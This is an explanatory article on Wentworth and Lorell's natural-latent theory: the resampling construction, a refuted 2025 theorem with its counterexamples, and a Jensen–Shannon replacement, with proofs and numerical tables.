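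1. Any observable nearly mediates between the other two. For example, I(X₂;X₃|X₁) is at most ε_med + ε_red, because Λ accounts for their dependence and X₁ already supplies most of what X₂ reveals about Λ.
2. X₁′ and X₃′ are the only redrawn values that depend on X₂, and by step 1 each could be drawn almost as well without it. Hence I(X′;X₂|X₁,X₃) is at most 2ε_med + 2ε_red, and likewise for X₁ and X₃.
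3. Let Λ be drawn independently of X′ given the observables. Adding Λ's own mediation error shows that, given Λ, each observable is independent of the other two and X′ to within 3ε_med + 2ε_red. Summing over the three observables gives I(X;X′|Λ) ≤ 9ε_med + 6ε_red.
4. A single observable determines the distribution of Λ to within ε_red, and adding this gives the bound.

The constants can be reduced. Step 4 conditions on one observable, so we only need to count the other two in step 3, which gives 6ε_med + 5ε_red.

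The 2024 proof does not depend on the theorem that Alfred and Jeremy refuted in 2025. That theorem, from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was about a latent redrawn from one observable. The 2024 proof always draws Λ from all the observables together, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and every inequality follows from the chain rule. The 2024 post has no correction, and when Lorell acknowledged the error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), he named only the later theorem.

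### A test with 24 observables

Wentworth and Lorell checked the construction on a normal distribution. Their hidden variable θ is standard normal, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The covariance matrix is known exactly, so the test involves no sampling or optimization. The table gives their results in bits.

| Error (bits) | θ | X′ |
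|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X′ performs almost exactly as well as θ, although the construction never uses θ. The strong redundancy error is large because 24 measurements locate θ much more precisely than one does. It is still far below the constant latent's mediation error, which is 24.6 bits here.

The post then concludes that no latent of this system has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. The proof doesn't support this, because its constants are specific to three observables. The same four steps with n observables give

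n² ε_med + (n² − n + 1) ε_red,

which equals the published bound at n = 3 but becomes 576ε_med + 553ε_red at n = 24. The test therefore rules out latents whose errors are all below about 0.002 bits, while the published constants would have ruled out anything below 0.13.

Some growth with n is unavoidable. Suppose 23 of 24 observables are independent fair bits and the last is their parity (whether their sum is odd). The constant latent has a mediation error of one bit and no redundancy error, so the published constants would limit the errors of X′ to nine bits. But each bit is determined by the other 23, so every redrawn value equals the original, and X′ is a copy of all the observables, with a strong redundancy error of 22 bits.

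### The two-bit example

For two observables, the construction draws X′ from P[X|Y] and Y′ from P[Y|X], and the latent is the pair (X′,Y′). In the earlier example, X is a fair bit and Y differs from it with probability 0.1. So X′ is a copy of Y and Y′ is a copy of X, each with a 10 percent chance of error.

If X is known, Y′ says nothing more about Y, so the redundancy error comes entirely from X′. It disagrees with Y 10 percent of the time and with X 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p,

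I(X′,Y′;Y|X) = H(X′|X) − H(X′|Y) = h(0.18) − h(0.1) = 0.471 − 0.325 = 0.146 nats.

By symmetry, the other redundancy error is also 0.146. The mediation error is 0.062, less than either redundancy error, as the first half of the theorem requires. The table compares this latent's errors, in nats, with those of other latents for the same bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, X known | Redundancy error, Y known | Stochastic total | Largest error |
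|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Constructed pair (X′,Y′) | 0.062 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.355 | 0.146 |
| X′ alone | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.146 |
| Lowest total | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.186 | 0.070 |

(Totals may differ slightly from the sums of the rounded entries.)

The constructed pair's largest error is less than half that of either trivial latent, but its total error is higher than the copy's. By Yu's theorem, the latent in the last row has the lowest possible total error, which is about half the constructed pair's. When the bits agree, this latent has a 4.4 percent chance of differing from their common value, and when they disagree, it is a fair coin flip.

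### Why two observables are not enough

The competitive bound doesn't cover this example, because Step 1 of its proof compares two observables given a third, and this example has only two. No bound of this kind can hold for two observables, whatever its constants, although Wentworth and Lorell expected that a proof for that case could be found and would probably improve the constants.

Suppose X is a random string of 1000 bits, and Y equals X with probability 0.99 and is otherwise a different string chosen at random. A good latent reports the shared string if X and Y match and "no match" if they don't. Its mediation error is practically zero. Given either string alone, the only uncertainty about the latent is whether the strings match, so both redundancy errors are h(0.01) = 0.056 nats, even in the deterministic version.

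The constructed latent has a redundancy error of about 6.9 nats, more than 120 times the good latent's. X′ is drawn from the distribution of X given Y, so it almost always equals Y, even when the strings differ. They differ about 1 percent of the time, and X′ then reveals a whole string, or 693 nats, that X alone doesn't. The ratio between the two latents' errors grows without limit as the strings get longer. For two observables, a large error in the constructed latent is therefore no evidence that a good latent doesn't exist.

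### What the construction requires and leaves undone

The formula requires the exact distribution of each observable given all the others. This is a short calculation for a small table or a normal distribution, but a table for n two-valued observables has 2ⁿ entries. If only samples are available, estimating these conditional distributions adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

The output is also as large as the original data. In the earlier example, two strings of 2k bits share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. Redrawing preserves the shared half and replaces the rest with new random bits. The constructed latent has zero stochastic error, but it contains two copies of the shared half and 2k bits of noise, so each deterministic redundancy error is 2k bits. The construction gives no method for separating the shared half from the noise. Compressing the latent can also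 reduce the stochastic errors. In the two-bit example, discarding Y′ lowers the total from 0.355 to 0.293.

A commenter on *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* asked how the method might find natural latents in Llama, a large language model. One author replied that he expected people to find a candidate by some other method and then check it against the conditions. He had previously thought the construction's central use was calculating latents, but now saw it as useful mainly for ruling out better latents, for instance when designing a toy environment whose natural latents are known in advance.

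## The 2025 resampling theorem, its numerical support and the counterexample

The 2024 construction produces a latent full of random noise, so it can't serve as a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. They conjectured that if some latent has a mediation error and two stochastic redundancy errors of at most ε, then some latent has a mediation error and two deterministic redundancy errors of at most a small multiple of ε (2 or 3 would suffice). The bound had to hold for every ε and shrink to zero with it, which excludes the trivial bound from the constant and copy latents.

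The conjecture is true when ε is zero. An exact natural latent exists only if the table splits into blocks, where each value of X and each value of Y belongs to a single block and X and Y are independent within each block. The block label is then a deterministic natural latent. When the errors are positive, the blocks can overlap, and the right label is no longer obvious. Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because deterministic latents are simpler to work with, and the conjecture would justify considering only those.

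### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in two posts in August 2025, starting with *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose a latent Λ has errors of at most ε, and Λ′ is a fresh draw from P[Λ|Y], so that one redundancy error, I(Λ′;X|Y), is zero. In the first post, they claimed that the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;Y|X), is at most 9ε.

The same theorem was meant to cover mediation. The joint distribution after resampling is P[Y] P[X|Y] P[Λ|Y], in which X and Λ have identical roles, so redrawing Λ from P[Λ|Y] has the same effect as redrawing X from P[X|Y]. Swapping X and Λ in the theorem turns its conclusion into a bound of 9ε on the mediation error, I(X;Y|Λ′).

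The second post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, turned Λ′ into a deterministic latent by merging some of its values. It begins by replacing Λ′ with a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good on all three errors. An error can't fall below zero, so this latent also has I(Λ;X|Y) = 0. The proof then assumes that the latent minimizes a weighted sum of the errors, with weights w₀ on mediation, w₁ on I(Λ;Y|X) and w₂ on I(Λ;X|Y). As in the equal-weight case, the first-order condition makes a certain expression take the same value for every λ that can occur in a cell. Because P[λ|x,y] = P[λ|y] here, the expression reduces to

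w₁ ln P[λ|y] + w₀ ln P[λ] − (w₀+w₁) ln P[λ|x].

Suppose two values, λ₁ and λ₂, can both occur with the same y. Equating their expressions gives

w₁ ln(P[λ₁|y]/P[λ₂|y]) = (w₀+w₁) ln(P[λ₁|x]/P[λ₂|x]) − w₀ ln(P[λ₁]/P[λ₂]).

The left-hand side depends only on y and the right-hand side only on x. If every x can occur with every y, both sides must be constant. The ratio P[λ₁|x]/P[λ₂|x] is then the same for every x, so λ₁ and λ₂ give the same distribution over X. Merging them does not increase any of the errors. After all such merges, each y allows only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of Y. Its deterministic error H(Λ|Y) is zero, and H(Λ|X) equals I(Λ;Y|X), which is at most 9ε.

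A commenter illustrated the result with a bathroom mirror that fogs up at some temperatures and skin that gets goose pimples at some temperatures. The exact temperature is a stochastic latent, since neither observation determines it. Wentworth replied that the merged latent would probably only distinguish temperatures that fog the mirror from those that don't.

The proof shows that a suitable Pareto-optimal latent exists but does not give a way to find one. Wentworth suggested starting from the resampled latent and improving it in a chosen direction until it reaches an optimum. He also said that the numerical work had not led them to the proof. When he and Lorell optimized latents directly, the results often lacked the structure that allows merging, and they recognized it in the other cases only after learning from the algebra what to look for. He concluded that Pareto optimality was not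 enough and that the resampling step was essential.

### A gap in the merging step

Resampling isn't enough either, as the two-bit example with a 10 percent flip probability shows. Let Λ′ be the noisy copy of Y from the earlier table (X′ alone). It has I(Λ′;X|Y) = 0, and its other two errors are 0.146 nats each. Every function of the single bit Y is either constant, with an error of 0.368 nats, or equivalent to a copy of Y, with an error of 0.325 nats. The merging argument is therefore invalid, because it implies that some function of Y has errors at least as low as those of Λ′.

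The problem is the weights. Suppose Λ′ begins to depend on X, beyond what Y explains, by a small amount δ. The error that was zero rises only in proportion to δ², while the other two can change in proportion to δ. With any positive weight on those two errors, some small change therefore lowers the weighted sum. A noisy latent like this one minimizes the sum only if all the weight is on the error that is already zero. But then w₀ = w₁ = 0, so the equation for λ₁ and λ₂ becomes 0 = 0 and doesn't imply that they should be merged.

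Wentworth's procedure can't produce a deterministic latent in this example without increasing one of the errors. The example doesn't refute the conjecture, because the copy's error of 0.325 is less than five times the best stochastic latent's largest error of about 0.07. The later refutation, in October 2025, was of the resampling theorem, the other half of the proof.

### The search for the worst case

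Wentworth and Lorell had tested the resampling theorem numerically. They maximized I(Λ′;Y|X), a redundancy error of the resampled latent Λ′, while constraining the original latent's total redundancy error, I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X). The search used probability tables rather than samples, and it varied the distribution of the observables X and Y as well as the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell plotted the largest resampled error they found against the constrained sum of the original errors. On the steepest part of the curve, the sum was about 0.005 and the resampled error about 0.02, a ratio of roughly 4. If both original errors equal ε, their sum is 2ε, so they read the plot as evidence for a bound of about 8ε. But in the worst cases, one original error was five to ten times the other. The resampled error was then only 4.4 to 4.8 times the larger original error, and they expected that a better proof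 could reduce the constant from 9 to about 4.

They compared the ratio of 4 with a proven limit of 9/2, but that limit assumes that the two original errors are equal. The theorem as stated allows a ratio of up to 9 when they are unequal. Keeping the errors separate in the proof would give

I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ (2√I(Λ;X|Y) + √I(Λ;Y|X))²,

which is at most 5 times their sum.

A further plot also included the mediation error in the sum, and the ratio fell to roughly 1, suggesting a bound of 3ε for a natural latent. The best latent for the two-bit example fits this pattern. Its total error is 0.186, and redrawing it from Y gives a redundancy error of about 0.16.

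Both plots were noisy. Wentworth and Lorell presumed that the optimizer had occasionally failed to find the maximum, and they had no explanation for an irregularity near 0.4 in the second plot. Such failures can make a false theorem look more plausible, because a numerical maximum is only a lower bound on the true one. The ratio of 4 therefore showed that the constant had to be at least about 4, but it did not prove that 4, or even 9, was enough.

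The theorem's proof also indicated where to look for larger ratios. Suppose Λ is replaced by a constant with probability 1 − p. This multiplies both redundancy errors of Λ, and the error after resampling, by p, so any ratio that occurs at one level of error also occurs at every smaller level. The largest ratios must therefore appear closest to the origin of the plot, where the errors are hardest to compute and to see on an ordinary scale.

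### The invalid approximation

The proof used this scaling to consider only arbitrarily small errors. It then replaced the KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, H²(P,Q) = Σ(√P − √Q)². When P and Q are nearly proportional in every cell, D(P‖Q) is approximately 2H². The proof connected P[Λ|Y] to P[Λ′|X] by three steps, each with a Hellinger distance of at most √(ε/2). Hellinger distances obey the triangle inequality, so the total distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring it gives the factor of 9.

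Alfred and Jeremy studied the proof, hoping to improve the constant. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, and they spent the next several days checking it. Their comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* pointed to the approximation D ≈ 2H², which requires the ratio of Q to P to be close to one. Scaling the errors down doesn't change that ratio.

In their illustration, an event has probability zp under P and zq under Q, and z shrinks toward zero. The difference between the square roots of the probabilities also shrinks, but the ratio of the expansion's third-order term to the probability stays the same. If p is 100 times q, for example, the divergence is about 3.62 zp and the approximation gives 1.62 zp, however small z becomes.

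Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the troublesome term still vanishes because the whole expansion is multiplied by P. It does, but the terms the proof keeps vanish at the same rate. They soon agreed that the step was invalid.

Most of the geometric argument can be saved. The inequality D ≥ H² holds for all distributions, so small KL errors imply small Hellinger distances, to which the triangle inequality applies. The proof fails when it converts the final Hellinger distance back into a KL divergence. There is no general upper bound on D in terms of H², because D can be much larger if an event is far more likely under P than under Q.

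### A counterexample with three cells

Alfred and Jeremy's comment included a counterexample in which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. A simpler table shows how this can happen.

Let X be a fair bit. If X is 0, Λ is a fair coin flip, and if X is 1, Λ is always 0. Y equals X, except that with a small probability m, X is 1 and Y is 0. The pair (X,Y) is therefore (0,0) with probability 1/2, (1,1) with probability 1/2 − m, and (1,0) with probability m.

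Given X, the latent doesn't depend on Y, so I(Λ;Y|X) is zero. The other error, I(Λ;X|Y), is about m ln 2. It comes from the rare pair (1,0), where learning X removes the one bit of uncertainty about Λ that remains after learning Y.

Now draw Λ′ from P[Λ|Y]. When Y is 0, Λ′ is almost exactly a fair coin flip, even if X is 1. The combination X = 1 and Λ′ = 1, which was impossible with the original latent, now occurs with probability m/2. Given X = 1 alone, Λ′ = 1 has a probability of only about m, but given Y = 0 as well it has a probability of about 1/2. Learning Y thus changes the prediction by a factor of 1/(2m), and the resulting error is

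I(Λ′;Y|X) ≈ ½ m (ln(1/m) + 1 − 2 ln 2).

Dividing by m ln 2 gives a ratio that grows with ln(1/m), without any limit.

| m | Redundancy error before resampling (nats) | Redundancy error after resampling (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻² | 3.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.7 |
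| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 149 |

(Since I(Λ;Y|X) is zero before resampling, the other error is both the maximum and the sum.)

The theorem assumes every combination of X, Y and Λ has positive probability, but this table contains zeros. Replacing the zeros with small enough probabilities changes the ratio as little as desired, because the errors vary continuously with the table.

### Lorell's strengthened family

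Alfred and Jeremy credit Lorell with helping them strengthen their counterexamples until the error was unbounded. The family in the comment thread has eight probabilities: two equal to a, three equal to c, one each equal to b and rb, and a remainder d that brings the total to one. The values were a = 0.25, b = 10⁻⁹⁰, c = 10⁻⁹¹ and r = 20 million. When b = 10c, the ratio of the error after resampling to the sum of the original errors approaches 5(r+1)/11 as c goes to zero. This limit grows without bound as r increases.

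The following arrangement gives exactly that limit:

| X, Y | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | c | c |
| 1, 0 | rb | b |
| 1, 1 | d | c |

It is the three-cell example with tiny probabilities in place of the zeros, and (r+1)b corresponds to m.

For r = 20 million, the limiting ratio is about 9.1 million, but the ratio at the listed values is about 137. The limit applies when ln(1/c) is much larger than r, and ln(1/c) is only 210 when c is 10⁻⁹¹. So the ratio has no upper bound, but it grows slowly, and in the three-cell table making m ten times smaller adds about 1.7.

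### Why the searches missed it

Wentworth and Lorell had already seen numerical counterexamples with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had attributed them to numerical error. One of the two people who refuted the theorem was so sure of the same explanation that he spent a full day looking for the error in his code. By then, he and his colleague had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step.

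The suspicion was reasonable, because standard floating-point numbers carry only about 16 significant digits. They can store 10⁻⁹⁰ on its own, but subtracting it from 1/2 leaves exactly 1/2. The KL errors are sums of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. If the individual terms are of ordinary size, rounding leaves an uncertainty of around 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁷ in the sum, and an error of 10⁻⁸³ is lost. Dividing one such result by another can produce almost any number, so a rounding failure can look like a real counterexample.

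Rounding is only part of the explanation, because the three-cell table exceeds the claimed factor of 9 when m is one in a million, and double-precision arithmetic can compute its errors to several digits there. A softmax search would still have trouble reaching that table, because the search slows down near tiny probabilities, as it does near a copy latent. Also, on a plot whose steepest visible part is near 0.005, an error of 0.0000007 is indistinguishable from zero.

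Alfred and Jeremy confirmed their counterexample with sympy, a Python library that can calculate to any chosen number of digits. But they found that sympy sometimes lost precision without warning, which on a few occasions caused substantial errors in their KL divergences. They eventually switched to Mathematica. Analytic limits like Lorell's avoid this problem because they don't depend on calculating a small difference numerically.

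### Maximum or sum in the denominator

One of the counterexamples in the notebook took the mediation error into account. Alfred and Jeremy reported a ratio above 9.77 for it, but Wentworth and Lorell got about 3.4 from the same parameters. Both calculations were correct. The higher figure is the error after resampling divided by the largest of the three original errors, while the lower one, 3.39 to two decimals, is the same error divided by their sum.

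The sum of three errors is between one and three times the largest, so the two ratios can differ by up to a factor of three. Here they differ by a factor of 2.88, so the three original errors were almost equal. The maximum is the right denominator for a theorem that assumes each error is at most ε, but the ratio to compare with Wentworth and Lorell's plot uses the sum. That ratio is 3.39 for the counterexample, well above the value of about 1 in their plot.

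With larger observables, the ratio has no upper bound even when the denominator includes mediation. For example, when the good latent is redrawn given Y for the earlier pair of 1000-bit strings, as with the 2024 construction, the redundancy error is about 6.9 nats, roughly 60 times the sum of the original errors. Longer strings raise the ratio further. This counterexample does not rely on mismatches with probabilities as tiny as 10⁻⁹⁰, but its table is far too large for a direct search.

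### Chainability

After confirming the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell gave a probability above 80 percent that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They first considered a different error measure, which would sum over the latent before comparing distributions, so that the error depended only on a factorization's predictions about X and Y. A commenter pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial. Summing P[X,Y] P[Λ|X] over Λ always gives P[X,Y], so the error would be zero for every latent. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form of the measure didn't work for redundancy.

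Another commenter worried that it could also hide failures of mediation. This does happen if X and Y are independent fair bits and Λ records whether they agree. The usual mediation error is 0.693 nats, because either bit determines the other once Λ is given. But each bit is still fair given Λ, so the factorized distribution has the correct marginal over (X,Y) and the new error is zero.

They pursued a conjecture called chainability as a replacement. Each condition on a natural latent corresponds to a factorization. We can impose that factorization on any distribution by multiplying the relevant factors together, and the error is the KL divergence of the result from the original distribution. Chainability holds if imposing two factorizations one after the other gives an error of at most a constant times the sum of the errors from imposing each one separately.

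The first version combined redundancy with mediation. Let

S = P[X,Y] P[Λ|Y],

which is the distribution that results from resampling, and then force S to satisfy mediation:

S′ = S[Λ] S[X|Λ] S[Y|Λ].

The conjecture was that D(P‖S′) is at most n times I(Λ;X|Y) + I(X;Y|Λ), for some constant n. (The comment has S in place of S′, evidently by mistake, since the divergence to S is the first of these two errors.) A quick numerical test suggested that n = 1 was enough.

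Wentworth and Lorell also considered a general version, for factorizations described by arbitrary graphs, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to it. The versions needed for natural latents still appeared to hold. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove those versions by treating each factorization as a map from distributions to distributions. If no map increases the distance between two distributions, and the distance obeys the triangle inequality, then applying two maps in succession moves a distribution no farther than the sum of the distances each map would move it alone. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so they needed a distance that did and that agreed with the KL errors at P.

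For two redundancy conditions, they found a more direct proof after discussing the problem with a language model. Let S be as above, and define

Q = P[X,Y] P[Λ|X]

T = P[X,Y] S[Λ|X].

Q satisfies redundancy given X, and T comes from forcing that same condition on S. The theorem is

D(P‖T) ≤ D(P‖S) + D(P‖Q) = I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

The proof has two steps:

1. In both Q and T, Λ depends only on X, and Q has the same joint distribution of X and Λ as P. The divergence therefore splits exactly into D(P‖T) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖T).
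2. For each x, averaging P[Λ|x,Y] over Y gives Q's distribution of Λ, and averaging P[Λ|Y] with the same weights gives T's. By the log-sum inequality, averaging two sets of distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them, so D(Q‖T) ≤ D(P‖S).

A similar argument proves the version with mediation, with n = 1 as the test had suggested. Since S and P have the same joint distribution of Y and Λ,

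D(P‖S′) = I(X;Y|Λ) + E[ D(P[X|Λ] ‖ S[X|Λ]) ].

For each λ, averaging P[X|Y,λ] over Y gives P[X|λ], and averaging P[X|Y] with the same weights gives S[X|λ]. By the log-sum inequality, the last term is therefore at most the average divergence between P[X|Y,Λ] and P[X|Y], which is I(Λ;X|Y).

These results don't restore the resampling theorem, because they average over the original distribution P, while the redundancy error of the resampled latent, D(S‖T), is an average over the resampled distribution S. In the three-cell example, D(P‖T) is only about m/2, below the bound of m ln 2. The combination X = 1 and Λ = 1 never occurs under P, so the very low probability T gives it adds nothing to D(P‖T). Under S the same combination occurs with probability m/2, which makes the ratio of D(S‖T) to the original error grow without limit.

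Lorell then replaced KL with a symmetric divergence in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The April conjecture, stated in KL errors, was not proved until August 2026.

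## Jensen–Shannon errors and a gradient-descent search for violations

Lorell published his replacement for the resampling theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* on October 31, 2025, about two weeks after learning of the counterexample. The new theorem measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence and covers both the redundancy and mediation conditions.

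### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

The JS divergence compares two distributions U and V with their average, W = ½(U+V):

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖W) + ½ D(V‖W).

dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for a Python library, gives an equivalent form: the entropy of the average minus the average of the two entropies. Lorell offers a more intuitive reading. Flip a fair coin, and draw a sample from U if it lands heads and from V if it lands tails. The JS divergence is the information that the sample gives about the coin.

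The JS divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, because that is the entropy of a fair coin. It reaches that limit only if U and V have no outcome in common. W is at least half of U and half of V in every cell, so the ratios inside the logarithms never exceed two, even where the ratio between U and V is extreme.

The proof also needs the triangle inequality, which the square root of the JS divergence obeys. Going from U to V through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. The KL divergence can violate this inequality even when made symmetric. *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* takes three coins that land heads 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time and adds the KL divergences in both directions. The sums for the first and second coins and for the second and third add up to 0.135, while the sum for the first and third is 0.270. The square roots of these sums also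 break the inequality (0.517 through the second coin against 0.520 directly). The square roots of the JS divergences satisfy it, with 0.182 through the second coin and 0.180 directly.

JS errors are numerically smaller than KL errors. If two distributions are close in every cell, their JS divergence is about a quarter of their KL divergence. For the two bits that differ 10 percent of the time, the JS error is 0.102 for the constant latent (0.368 in KL) and 0.085 for the copy latent (0.325 in KL).

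### The theorem and its proof

Let P be the joint distribution of X, Y and Λ. As in the chainability proofs, S = P[X,Y] P[Λ|Y] and Q = P[X,Y] P[Λ|X] each satisfy one redundancy condition. The distribution N = P[Λ] P[X|Λ] P[Y|Λ] satisfies mediation.

The original errors are ε₁ = JS(P‖S), ε₂ = JS(P‖Q) and ε_med = JS(P‖N). Lorell redraws the latent from P[Λ|X]. Exchanging X and Y gives the version for a latent Λ′ drawn from P[Λ|Y], as in the August theorem. The joint distribution is then S, so the redundancy error with Y known is zero. The other two errors satisfy

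redundancy error with X known ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

mediation error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

Both are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med), a simpler but looser bound.

Suppose all three original errors are 0.01. Their square roots are 0.1, so each bound is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09, while the simpler bound gives 0.15. Equal errors can therefore grow at most ninefold. Since no JS error exceeds 0.693, the theorem gives no useful bound once each of the three errors reaches 0.077.

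The bounds depend more on ε₁ than on the other errors. If ε₁ is 0.01 and the others are zero, each bound is 0.04. If ε₁ is zero, redrawing changes nothing, and the bounds reduce to ε₂ and ε_med. Redrawing from the observable that leaves the smaller redundancy error therefore gives a smaller redundancy bound.

The proof follows a path from S to the distribution that measures its error. For redundancy, that distribution is T = P[X,Y] S[Λ|X], and for mediation it is N′ = S[Λ] S[X|Λ] S[Y|Λ]. Writing δ for the square root of the JS divergence, the argument has three steps:

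1. By the triangle inequality, δ(S,T) ≤ δ(S,P) + δ(P,Q) + δ(Q,T). The first two distances are √ε₁ and √ε₂.
2. Likewise, δ(S,N′) ≤ δ(S,P) + δ(P,N) + δ(N,N′), where the first two distances are √ε₁ and √ε_med.
3. The last distance is at most √ε₁ in both cases. Q and T generate Y from X in the same way, and N and N′ generate Y from Λ in the same way. Within each pair, the only difference is that one member has P's joint distribution of X and Λ and the other has S's. Ignoring Y can't make P and S easier to tell apart, so the divergence between these joint distributions is at most JS(P‖S) = ε₁.

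Squaring the sums gives the bounds. Lorell's version of the third step starts from the joint convexity of the JS divergence, which follows from that of KL.

Because the proof measures the errors in JS from start to finish, it avoids the conversion back to KL that broke the August proof.

### Why the KL counterexamples do not carry over

In the three-cell counterexample, redrawing the latent raises the JS error by less than a factor of two, however small the probability m that X and Y differ:

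| m | JS error before redrawing | JS error after redrawing | JS ratio | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.67 | 3.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.80 | 9.7 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 1.80 | 149 |

The JS ratio levels off at 1 + ln 2/(3 ln(4/3)), or about 1.80. The theorem allows a ratio of up to 4, since the table's other redundancy error is zero. A commenter on Lorell's post traced the difference between the KL and JS results to the averaging. The KL theorem's assumption and conclusion average over different distributions, whereas the JS divergence weights both equally.

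The contrast is even larger for the earlier pair of 1000-bit strings, where redrawing the good latent raised the KL redundancy error to about 6.9 nats. A mismatch between the strings can add no more than ln 2 to the JS error, however long they are. Redrawing raises the JS redundancy error only from 0.0101 to 0.0103.

A small KL error implies a small JS error. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) derives a tight lower bound on the KL divergence in terms of the JS divergence. Lorell's theorem therefore applies to any latent with small KL errors, but it guarantees only that the redrawn latent has small JS errors. The redrawn latent's KL errors may be much larger. At m = 10⁻⁶, its KL error is 17 times its JS error, and this ratio grows as m shrinks.

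Changing the divergence also does nothing to close the separate gap in the August proof's merging step.

### The dispute over which divergence to use

Lorell called the JS divergence "somewhat ad-hoc" compared with KL. He said that he and Wentworth wanted a more solid justification for their choice of error function, and he left open whether they should switch everything over. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) describes the JS divergence as a standard tool in statistics, information theory and machine learning, but that does not explain why it should measure the quality of a latent.

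One commenter objected to the wish for a symmetric KL divergence. They argued that KL measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one, so it should treat the two differently, and anyone who wants it to be symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. The commenter had no view on whether KL suited this theorem. Someone else asked whether the interpretation still works for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. A reply defended KL for natural latents specifically, arguing that the theory predicts which abstractions different minds will converge on, and that minds should prefer models with a low KL divergence because it measures how much worse they compress and predict the world when using the wrong distribution.

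That defence has some force against the JS theorem. In the three-cell table, someone who predicts the redrawn latent from X alone will occasionally see a value they considered almost impossible. Under KL, the penalty for this surprise grows with ln(1/m) and corresponds to extra code length. The JS divergence limits the penalty without improving the prediction. If the errors matter because they measure prediction loss, the JS theorem leaves the original question open.

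The proof also works for other measures, so it isn't a reason to choose the JS divergence. It uses only the facts that the square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality and that ignoring a variable can't increase the divergence. Both are also true of the squared Hellinger distance, so the same bounds hold for it. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, obeys the triangle inequality without a square root and gives bounds of 2ε₁ + ε₂ and 2ε₁ + ε_med.

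Switching to JS errors would also require an optimizer to minimize a different function, because JS errors don't obey the chain rule that gives the KL total error its simple formula.

In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, one of the two people who refuted the August theorem doubted that a new measure was necessary. He said he liked the current form of the errors, and that in a week of partly manual searching he had always found a deterministic latent whose KL error was within a factor of two of the best stochastic latent's.

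### The search for a violation

The earlier counterexample prompted a commenter on Lorell's post to look for a counterexample to the new theorem. The commenter asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to write the code, and admitted to not having read it. Its first script checked the bounds on four fixed examples, the largest a random 3×4×2 table. When the bounds held on all four, the commenter asked for a search by gradient descent.

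The resulting PyTorch program searches for a joint distribution P[X,Y,Λ] that maximizes the amount by which an error after redrawing exceeds its bound. It represents the entire joint table as a softmax of unrestricted parameters, which it optimizes using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1. By default, the table is 3×3×3 and the program makes 5 random starts of 2,000 steps each. In the error calculations, it raises any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value.

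A search for a natural latent keeps P[X,Y] fixed and adjusts only P[Λ|X,Y], whereas this program also changes the distribution of the observables. A successful run would return a table that violates the theorem, not the best latent for any particular data. A failed run would not show how easy such latents are to find.

The program as run used 3 starts instead of 5 and began with a 3×3×2 table. Its first target was the redundancy error that redrawing makes exactly zero. All three starts finished with values within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of zero, which is rounding error. The second target was the redundancy bound. At the first step, the error was below its bound by 0.076, 0.012 and 0.166 in the three starts. By step 200, every start was giving "not a number" values, and this continued until the end. The program then crashed before it reached the mediation bound or the larger tables. Of the theorem's two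 nontrivial bounds, this run therefore tested the redundancy bound for only the first few steps and didn't test the mediation bound.

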